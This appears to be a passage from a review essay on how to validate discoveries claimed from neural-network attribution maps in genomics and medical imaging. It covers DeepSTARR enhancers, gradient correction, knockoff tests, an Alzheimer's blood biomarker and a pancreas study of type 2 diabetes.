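A protein can attach to DNA without affecting any gene, so binding data do not show what an enhancer does. *DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (de Almeida, Reiter and colleagues, 2021) used direct measurements of enhancer activity in fruit fly cells. The measurements came from STARR-seq, a method developed in their laboratory that inserts millions of DNA fragments into identical surroundings and counts the RNA that each one causes the cell to make.

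De Almeida and colleagues trained a network, DeepSTARR, on these measurements. According to *EvoAug*, a later paper that used the same data, the network takes 249 DNA letters and predicts two kinds of activity, one for genes that guide development and one for "housekeeping" genes. The review *AI-Assisted Rational Design and Activity Prediction of Biological Elements* reports a correlation of 0.74 between predicted and measured activity. De Almeida and colleagues interpreted the network with DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT.

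They found that two copies of the same motif can differ in importance, depending on the letters beside them and the distance to other motifs. Simply counting motifs would miss this. They tested such rules on more than 40,000 natural and mutated enhancers from flies and humans, and report that the experiments confirmed the rules in both species.

They also designed artificial enhancers with chosen levels of activity. According to the review, these levels ranged nearly 800-fold, from 0.8 to 630. This is good evidence that the network had learned how sequence affects activity in these cells. The designed sequences do not occur in nature, so their activity cannot be a by-product of where a fragment came from. It is weaker evidence about the attribution maps, because a program can search for sequences with high predicted activity without computing a map.

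*Enhancers display constrained sequence flexibility and context-specific modulation of motif function* (2023) describes a later experiment by the same laboratory. The researchers replaced eight letters of a strong fly enhancer, covering a motif called GATA, with all 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations of the four DNA letters and measured the activity of each variant. According to de Almeida, only certain sequences work at a given position, but these are quite diverse. An attribution map of the natural enhancer could mark the GATA motif correctly without showing that other sequences would work in its place.

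STARR-seq, which was used to test DeepSTARR, measures thousands of sequences, but away from their normal place in the genome. It therefore shows what a fragment can do, but not what the cell needs it for. Chromosome editing, which was used to test BPNet, examines a fragment in its normal place but is much slower. In both cases, the group that made the predictions also ran the main experiments.

### Noise from impossible DNA

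A DeepLIFT map of DNA can also contain errors unrelated to biology. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always add up to 1. The network is never trained on inputs with any other total, so its behaviour on them is arbitrary.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, showed that this arbitrary behaviour adds noise to the gradient. A simple example uses two networks that read a single position:

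First network: 2*a*

Second network: 2*a* + 10(*a* + *c* + *g* + *t* − 1)

The bracket is zero for any real letter, so the two networks always give the same output, but their gradients differ. Majdandzic and colleagues correct the gradient by subtracting the average of the four values at each position from each of those values, which makes the two networks' gradients identical.

| | First network | Second network |
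|---|---|---|
| Gradient for A, C, G, T | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 12, 10, 10, 10 |
| Corrected gradient | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT score of a C, reference of four zeros | 0 | 10 |
| DeepLIFT score of a C, reference of 0.25 for each letter | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two rows apply DeepLIFT's Linear rule and add up the four contributions at the position. A reference of four zeros doesn't represent any letter, so DeepLIFT shows the same arbitrary behaviour. A reference made of letter frequencies or shuffled DNA avoids the problem in this example because its four numbers add up to 1.

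BPNet's maps used a reference of zeros. Avsec and colleagues chose it because its scores agreed best with simulated mutations, in which one changes a letter and runs the network again. Simulated mutations involve only real letters, so the comparison gives some protection against this kind of noise. But simulated mutations are prone to saturation when two motifs have the same effect, so they are an imperfect standard for choosing a reference.

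Majdandzic and colleagues found the problem in every network they examined, including DeepSTARR. In a typical map, the gradient at 20% to 40% of positions pointed more than 30 degrees away from the directions that real DNA allows. On artificial sequences with planted motifs, their correction made the maps more accurate. On real data, known motifs looked cleaner, but this does not show whether the correction would help with an unknown motif. They warn that the correction removes only this source of noise.

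### When maps disagree

The example of the two networks also shows how models trained on the same data can make the same predictions but produce different maps. A network's weights start at random values. Training adjusts them to improve predictions, so differences that never affect predictions on real DNA can remain. Majdandzic and colleagues trained each of their networks 50 times on artificial data and found that larger starting values led to more of this noise. For real data, where they did not know the right answer, they used the average map from several networks instead.

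Different methods can also give different results. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared DeepLIFT scores with those from Sharpr, an earlier method for scoring individual DNA letters, using the same measurements of enhancer activity. The researchers averaged each method's scores over about 328,000 places that matched a known motif. At least one method marked 51,730 places as significant, but both marked only 10,556, about a fifth. This overlap was four times what would be expected by chance, and the correlation between the scores was 0.43.

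Some of this disagreement may come from the cut-off for significance, since a motif just above it in one method could fall just below it in the other. Even so, a researcher who used one list to choose motifs to edit would often pick some that were missing from the other. The five BPNet networks agreed much better on their main motifs, probably in part because each motif was an average over many places, which reduces the effect of noise in any one map.

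### Testing a motif in many backgrounds

A motif's score in one sequence also depends on what else the sequence contains. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, address this by inserting a pattern into many different sequences and averaging the change in the network's output:

importance = (1/*N*) × Σₙ [*f*(sequence *n* with the pattern) − *f*(sequence *n*)]

Suppose a network outputs 1 if a sequence contains motif A, motif B or both, and 0 otherwise. Adding A to a sequence that contains B changes nothing, so a researcher who studied only that sequence might conclude that A was unimportant. If 100 of 1,000 random sequences contain B and none contain A, adding A raises the output from 0 to 1 in the other 900, so its average importance is 0.9.

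Adding a motif to random background sequences gives better evidence that the network uses the motif than a single map does. It tests the motif directly, and using many backgrounds prevents one unusual sequence from deciding the result. The resulting number is also easy to interpret, because it is the average effect of adding the motif. Avsec and colleagues used the same procedure in their simulations to test two motifs at different distances.

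Koo and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts which RNA sequences a protein will bind. They found that the network responded to the number and spacing of motifs, how the RNA folds, and its content of Gs and Cs. Because a network may behave oddly on sequences unlike its training data, the team tried seven kinds of background sequence, including shuffled copies and real sequences with weak or strong binding.

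The method also needs a candidate pattern, which an attribution map can supply. For plant DNA, *TSPTFBS 2.0* describes taking motifs found by TF-MoDISco and inserting them at five positions in each of 1,000 sequences that the protein does not bind.

Koo and colleagues compare the procedure to a randomised trial, but its outcomes are the network's predictions, however many backgrounds a researcher uses. If the network had learned a bias from the experiment, such as a preference for Gs and Cs caused by the equipment, the simulation would reproduce it. Measuring the same sequences in the laboratory would remove this weakness, and a method like STARR-seq can measure thousands of them.

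### Newer sequence models

Later models try to separate biological signal from experimental bias more thoroughly. *ChromBPNet* predicts which parts of the DNA are accessible to proteins and corrects for the biases of the enzymes used to measure accessibility. Its developers used TF-MoDISco to find between 41 and 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines. Many belonged to proteins already known to matter in those cells, which is reassuring but not a new discovery.

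Researchers have also started to test designed enhancers in whole animals. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026) describes enhancers designed with models trained first on DNA accessibility across the genome and then on enhancers known to work in particular tissues. The team tested these designs in mouse embryos. This is a harder test than one in cultured cells, which lack an animal's variety of tissues. The review *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that models trained on laboratory cells may work poorly in living organisms, and that researchers need to confirm predicted effects by altering the DNA.

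### An Alzheimer's marker from blood

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, claims a discovery from a DNA model called Pleiades. Goodfire, which studies the insides of AI models, worked with Prima Mente, which built Pleiades. The model has 7 billion parameters and learned from DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them, called methylation. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from the short fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

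The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into simpler components, and used gradients rather than DeepLIFT to find which components affected the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

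They then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. They started with 2,478 measurements (seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome) and kept the 11 that were selected most consistently. They trained the classifier on 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
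|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals are too wide to show that it is more useful than methylation. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier can also fail on new data because a laboratory collected or processed the samples differently.

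The simple classifier is a useful check because it shows, without relying on Pleiades, that fragment length is informative, but it does not show why. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or a confounder, and that the work included no biological experiment. For example, if staff tended to store patients' blood for longer than other people's, that alone might make the fragments differ. As with the X-rays, testing people from another study would not expose a problem that both studies shared.

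People could also have detected this feature but had not noticed it. Researchers already measure fragment lengths to look for cancer, and the new suggestion was to use them systematically for Alzheimer's. Researchers cannot change the length of these fragments in a patient the way they can edit a motif in a cell, so a convincing test would need many more people, with blood from patients and healthy volunteers collected and stored in the same way. Goodfire says that tests in larger groups are under way.

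## What steps would validate a claimed discovery?

A researcher who claims that an attribution map has revealed a feature people cannot see makes four claims, and no single experiment can support them all. The table lists the necessary experiments in a workable order. The early ones need only images and computing time, so they can expose a false lead before anyone pays to recruit new patients or do laboratory work.

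| Step | Claim it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the network's accuracy at sites that supplied no training data | The network's success does not depend on how one site collects its data | Accuracy falls to about the level of guessing |
| 2. Plant a feature as faint as the one sought, and map a network that has to use it | The attribution method can find such a feature | The map misses the planted feature |
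| 3. Retrain the network several times, and also map networks with random weights or shuffled labels | The map reflects what networks learn from the true labels | Random networks give the same map, or every retrained network gives a different one |
| 4. Turn the map into a measurable quantity before seeing new data | The feature is definite enough to test | Two people who measure the same images get different values |
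| 5. Compare the quantity with the labels in new subjects, correcting for multiple tests and known confounders | The feature is informative, and not only because of those confounders | The classes do not differ, or the difference disappears after the corrections |
| 6. Alter only that quantity in an image and run the network again | The network uses the feature | The output does not change |
| 7. Change the feature in the world, where possible | The information comes from the thing studied | The predicted effect does not occur |
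| 8. Test people before and after teaching them the feature | People did not already perceive it | People use it before any training |

The four-phase method that Delavari and colleagues applied to the retina covers the fourth and fifth steps. They also tested people but skipped the sixth step.

### Checking the network and the map

Accuracy may fall at a new hospital because the network performs poorly on images from an unfamiliar scanner, even if the feature was not an artefact. Researchers can check this by training a second network on the new hospital's images alone. If that network also predicts the label accurately, the new images contain information about the label, although it may not be the same information the first network used.

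The attribution methods were unreliable on faint alterations in Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs. Planting a feature at several strengths and recording the weakest one that the map still marks is therefore worthwhile. If a feature is fainter than that, its absence from the map is not evidence that the network ignores it.

The case for mapping random networks comes partly from brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the model's internal values correlated with whether a film review was positive, although the model had learned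 nothing. Correcting for multiple tests removes that result, but the paper also warns of harder cases, in which an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

Different random networks answer different questions. One with random weights shows how much of a map comes from the image and the network's design. One trained on shuffled labels shows whether the true labels made any difference. Suppose researchers measure what share of a map's total score falls on fat cells, and do the same for networks trained on shuffled labels. The *p*-value is then

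*p* = (1 + number of shuffled-label networks with at least as large a share) / (1 + number of shuffled-label networks)

With 19 such networks, all with smaller shares than the real one, *p* is 1/20, or 0.05.

If retrained networks are equally accurate but their attribution maps highlight different features, the feature on the first map may be only one of several that are each enough to predict the label.

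### From a map to a measurement

Anyone who reads an attribution map makes many choices, including which attribution method to use, which patients to examine, and which property of the marked region to name. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A researcher who tries several methods and keeps the most appealing map therefore has several chances to find a plausible story.

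Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare inspecting such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. They recommend turning the impression into a number. Before seeing the new data, researchers claiming a discovery should also write down which class they expect to have the higher value, how they will test this, and which images they will exclude.

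The new data must come from new subjects. Suppose a researcher tests 20 measurements that are unrelated to the label. If the measurements are independent, the chance that at least one differs between the classes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher reports only that one, readers cannot tell that the other 19 failed. Training a network involves a much larger search of the same kind. The network learns whatever separates the labels in its training images, including chance differences between the sampled subjects, and a faithful map then highlights those differences.

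Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, treat a marked region as a hypothesis that the network has selected. Their *p*-values account for this selection, which limits how often a region appears significant by chance. This could help when new subjects are hard to find, but it would not expose a confounder, because a difference caused by a confounder does not arise by chance.

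Researchers must also control for what doctors already know about each patient. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, machine-learned tissue features were still associated with the spread of cancer in an external set of patients after controlling for known clinical variables. Some confounders are harder to control. Wulczyn and colleagues, who found the link between fat and survival in colon cancer, note that patients may have received different treatments, which could also have affected survival.

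### Does the feature add anything?

Sometimes a feature predicts a label only because it correlates with something researchers have already measured. The next table gives hypothetical figures for 200 people, half heavy and half light.

| | Fatty pancreas | Lean pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy people with diabetes | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Light people with diabetes | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
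| Everyone with diabetes | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Overall, people with a fatty pancreas have diabetes more than twice as often as the rest. But among people of similar weight, fat makes no difference. Statisticians say that diabetes is conditionally independent of fat, given weight. In general, a feature adds nothing if

P(label | feature, all other features) = P(label | all other features)

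*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) uses this as its definition of an unimportant feature.

*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes one way to check for it, the conditional randomisation test. Researchers make fake copies of the feature that keep its relationship with the other features but have no further connection to the label. In this example, they could shuffle the fat measurements among the heavy people and, separately, among the light people. On average, the copies would also give 42% and 18%, so the real measurement does no better than a fake one. Shuffling across all 200 people would be a mistake, because those copies would give about 30% in both columns, and the real measurement would look better than them only because heavy people have more fat.

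Knockoffs extend this idea to many features at once. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the method. Each feature gets one fake copy, its knockoff, which researchers make without looking at the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the statistical relationships among the features unchanged. A model then receives the originals and the knockoffs together, and each feature *j* gets a score

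*W*ⱼ = importance of feature *j* − importance of its knockoff

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of clear losers is therefore a good estimate of how many of the clear winners won by luck. For a threshold *t*,

estimated share of false discoveries = (1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*)

If ten features beat their knockoffs by at least *t* and one loses by at least *t*, the estimated share of false discoveries is 2/10, or 20%. *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure* (2018) explains that researchers choose the share they will tolerate in advance and use it to set the threshold *t*.

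Nearly any machine learning model can supply the importance scores, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022). Average DeepLIFT scores might therefore work, as long as the procedure cannot distinguish originals from knockoffs.

Good knockoffs are difficult to construct. The method also suits measured quantities better than pixels, because a pixel's neighbours nearly determine its value, so it adds almost no information beyond theirs. The method also needs a fair number of candidates. With six measurements, the lowest possible estimate of the share of false discoveries is 1/6, or 17%, so a researcher who tolerated only 10% would have to discard all six. The conditional randomisation test is a better choice for a short list.

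Neither test rules out suppressors. In the earlier example from brain recordings, the channel that contains only noise would pass, because it adds information about the signal when combined with the other channel. A claimed discovery should therefore predict the label on its own and also add information that other features don't provide. Even then, an unmeasured confounder could explain both results.

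### Changing the feature

Leavitt and Morcos give a series of increasingly strong hypotheses about neurons that respond to one feature. The weakest is that such neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague for any experiment to contradict. The strongest is that removing a neuron will reduce accuracy in proportion to how selectively it responds, and it includes the result to expect if a rival explanation is right.

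The same approach works for a feature in an image. "The network uses fat" is a weaker hypothesis than "enlarging the fatty areas by 10%, 20% and 30% will raise the diabetes score by increasing amounts, while enlarging equally pale areas without fat will not." If the score does not change, the network may still use fat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when researchers disable one part of a network, redundant parts can compensate. Researchers should therefore also alter the feature together with others that carry similar information.

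Experiments that change the feature itself are easiest with DNA, where Avsec and colleagues could edit a motif in a living cell. With patients, researchers can sometimes change a feature indirectly, for example through a randomised trial of a diet that reduces fat in the pancreas. Researchers can't do anything similar for sex or ancestry, so they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as measurements with other instruments.

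The last step, testing people before and after training, helps to show whether the feature was unnoticed or undetectable.

### Were the maps needed?

Passing all eight steps does not show that the attribution map helped people find the feature. Experts might have proposed equally good features without a map, or any picture that drew attention to the blood vessels might have worked as well. Studies often lack a control for these possibilities.

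The comparison proposed earlier for the retina would work for any such claim. It uses equally long lists of hypotheses from real maps, shuffled-label maps and experts working without maps. The lists should be mixed first so that the people testing the hypotheses do not know where each one came from. If the real maps lead to no more confirmed features than the shuffled-label maps, what the network learned contributed nothing, and if they do no better than the experts alone, the maps were unnecessary.

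A single study is probably too small for this comparison. Suppose five of 14 hypotheses from maps succeed, as in the retina study, and two of 14 hypotheses from experts do. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 35% and 15%, researchers would need about 73 hypotheses from each source. They would have to combine several studies to get that many.

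In colon cancer, the comparison with experts happened by accident. Wulczyn and colleagues' network led to a feature consisting of tumour cells near fat. Pathologists had independently defined a stricter feature, in which tumour cells directly touch fat cells. Reitsam and colleagues found this direct contact in 117 of 175 image patches showing the network's feature (66.9%) and in none of 125 patches without the network's feature.

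They also tested, in effect, whether the network's feature adds anything to the one pathologists had identified, direct contact between tumour and fat. Of 138 tumours without direct contact, about a third still had tumour cells near fat, and these patients did not have significantly worse outcomes. This suggests that the pathologists had already found most of what made the network's feature useful, although with only about 45 such patients, the study could have missed a modest effect. A later study of more than 4,000 patients, *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, found that direct contact was more common in tumours that deep learning had classified as high-risk.

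### Type 2 diabetes in the pancreas

In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) used DeepLIFT and other attribution methods to look for signs of type 2 diabetes in tissue from 100 pancreas surgery patients at two German hospitals. Of these patients, 35 had diabetes. Pathologists cannot identify the disease with much certainty from any known sign in such tissue.

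The researchers stained thin slices to show different kinds of cell and trained networks on those from 75 of the patients. On the other 25, the best network had an AUC of 0.956, using slices in which fluorescent dyes marked nerve fibres and two types of hormone-producing cell. The best network for conventional stains reached 0.895. If nine of the 25 patients had diabetes, matching the overall proportion, the 95% interval around 0.956 runs from roughly 0.86 to 1.

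Klein and colleagues do not report testing their networks at a third hospital, or training a network at one hospital and testing it on patients from the other. These tests matter because the proportion of patients with diabetes differed between the two hospitals. They trained 15 networks on different subsets of the patients and averaged the predictions, but they do not report planting a known feature in the data or producing attribution maps from randomised networks.

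Those checks would have been especially useful for the fat cells, which look almost white because preparing a conventional slice usually dissolves the fat. Klein and colleagues used a black reference for Integrated Gradients and a reference of zero for DeepLIFT. With such references, bright areas can get high scores whatever the network has learned.

The strongest part of the study was the step from maps to measurements. The researchers trained another network to outline fat cells, connective tissue and islets (the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones). They calculated areas, numbers and distances, and tested whether these predicted diabetes after adjusting for age, sex, BMI, pancreatitis, tumours and hospital. The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The last multiplies each *p*-value by six, the number of tissue measurements, as a simple correction for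 multiple tests.

| Measurement | Coefficient | *p* | *p* × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of connective tissue | 0.524 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Distance from islets to nearest fat | −0.633 | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| Number of fat-cell clusters | −0.401 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| Area of fat-cell clusters | 0.266 | 0.035 | 0.21 |
| Area of islets | −0.237 | 0.216 | 1 |
| Number of islets | 0.088 | 0.404 | 1 |

Klein and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple tests. With such a correction, the amount of connective tissue and the distance between islets and fat remain significant. Klein and colleagues also list smaller islets among the signs of diabetes, but that difference was significant only in a comparison that did not adjust for the other variables.

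A more serious problem is that the measurements were tested on the same 100 patients whose images had suggested them, and images from 75 of those patients had also been used to train the networks. The analysis also treated 600 slides as separate observations, although each patient contributed six slides with the same diabetes status. If the correlation between the measurements from one patient's slides is 0.5, the margins of error should be about √(1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.87 times as large. Only the result for connective tissue would then be significant, and it would no longer be significant after correction for six tests. An analysis with one average per patient would be better than this rough estimate.

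The fluorescent images supplied just one set of measurements per patient, and none of those measurements significantly predicted diabetes. Klein and colleagues point out that this analysis was less sensitive and could not include connective tissue. But the most accurate network used fluorescent images, so its success remains largely unexplained.

The study did not test how a network responded when the fat or connective tissue in an image was altered, or whether pathologists could learn the features. Tissue from a single operation also cannot show whether fat contributes to diabetes or results from it. Fat-cell clusters covered a larger area in patients who had had diabetes for longer, which fits either explanation. Klein and colleagues cite a six-year Japanese study in which pancreatic fat predicted later diabetes in lean people, so fat may come first in some cases.

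They present their results as a foundation for further research, which is fair. The images are publicly available, so other researchers could compute attribution maps for networks trained on shuffled labels, or edit the fat in the images, without recruiting new patients.

### What can go wrong

The pancreas study also shows how easily researchers can fit an explanation to an attribution map. The networks gave each patch of tissue a weight, called attention. With the conventional stain for fat cells, attention to fat was higher in people without diabetes, but with the fluorescent stain it was higher in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues took this contrast to suggest a potentially critical role for fat cells. If a difference in either direction counts as support, the attention scores could hardly have counted against the idea. Stating the expected direction beforehand would have solved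 this problem.

Selected examples can also mislead. If maps mark fat by accident in 10% of patients, a study of 100 patients will contain about ten such maps, which is more than enough for a convincing figure. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example lies in the whole distribution. Klein and colleagues avoided this risk by measuring attention in all 100 of their patients.

Mistakes matter most when people act on them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews arguments that draw on two medical examples. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave some patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats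 after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths. Neither case involved AI, but both treatments had a plausible mechanism, which an attribution map does not provide.

A correlation can also be used to support a false social claim. Someone who heard only that networks can identify race from X-rays might conclude that the networks detect anatomical differences between races, but Lotter showed that the X-ray machine's settings contribute to the result.

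### Do maps only need to inspire?

Some researchers would consider much of this procedure unnecessary. They think a map only has to suggest a hypothesis, and if the hypothesis passes a proper test, it doesn't matter whether the map was faithful. Leavitt and Morcos themselves accept that a method can supply an intuition that researchers can test with other methods. Blackman and Veerapen think that explanations of medical AI may reveal unknown relationships. They expect some of these leads to fail and regard that as a normal part of science.

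A test on new patients can settle a claim about the thing studied, such as whether men have more vessel junctions in the retina, even if the attribution map was wrong. But the test cannot show that the network used the junctions, or that the discovery should be credited to the map.

The source of a hypothesis also affects how far to trust a positive result. Suppose researchers test ten hypotheses, with a 5% chance of accepting a false one and an 80% chance of accepting a true one. If only one of the ten is true, they will accept on average 0.8 true hypotheses and 0.45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries will be false. If five are true, about 6% will be false. A result with the same *p*-value is therefore much more trustworthy when the maps are a good source of hypotheses. Researchers can find out whether the maps are a good source only by checking them or by counting how often the hypotheses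 they suggest succeed.

Mengaldo, in his chapter of the roadmap by Dale and colleagues, argues for a stricter standard: explanations should count as unusable if they are inaccurate, differ between methods or cannot be reproduced. This seems too strict for a first lead that someone will test on new subjects anyway, but it is reasonable for a study that reports an attribution map without testing it further.
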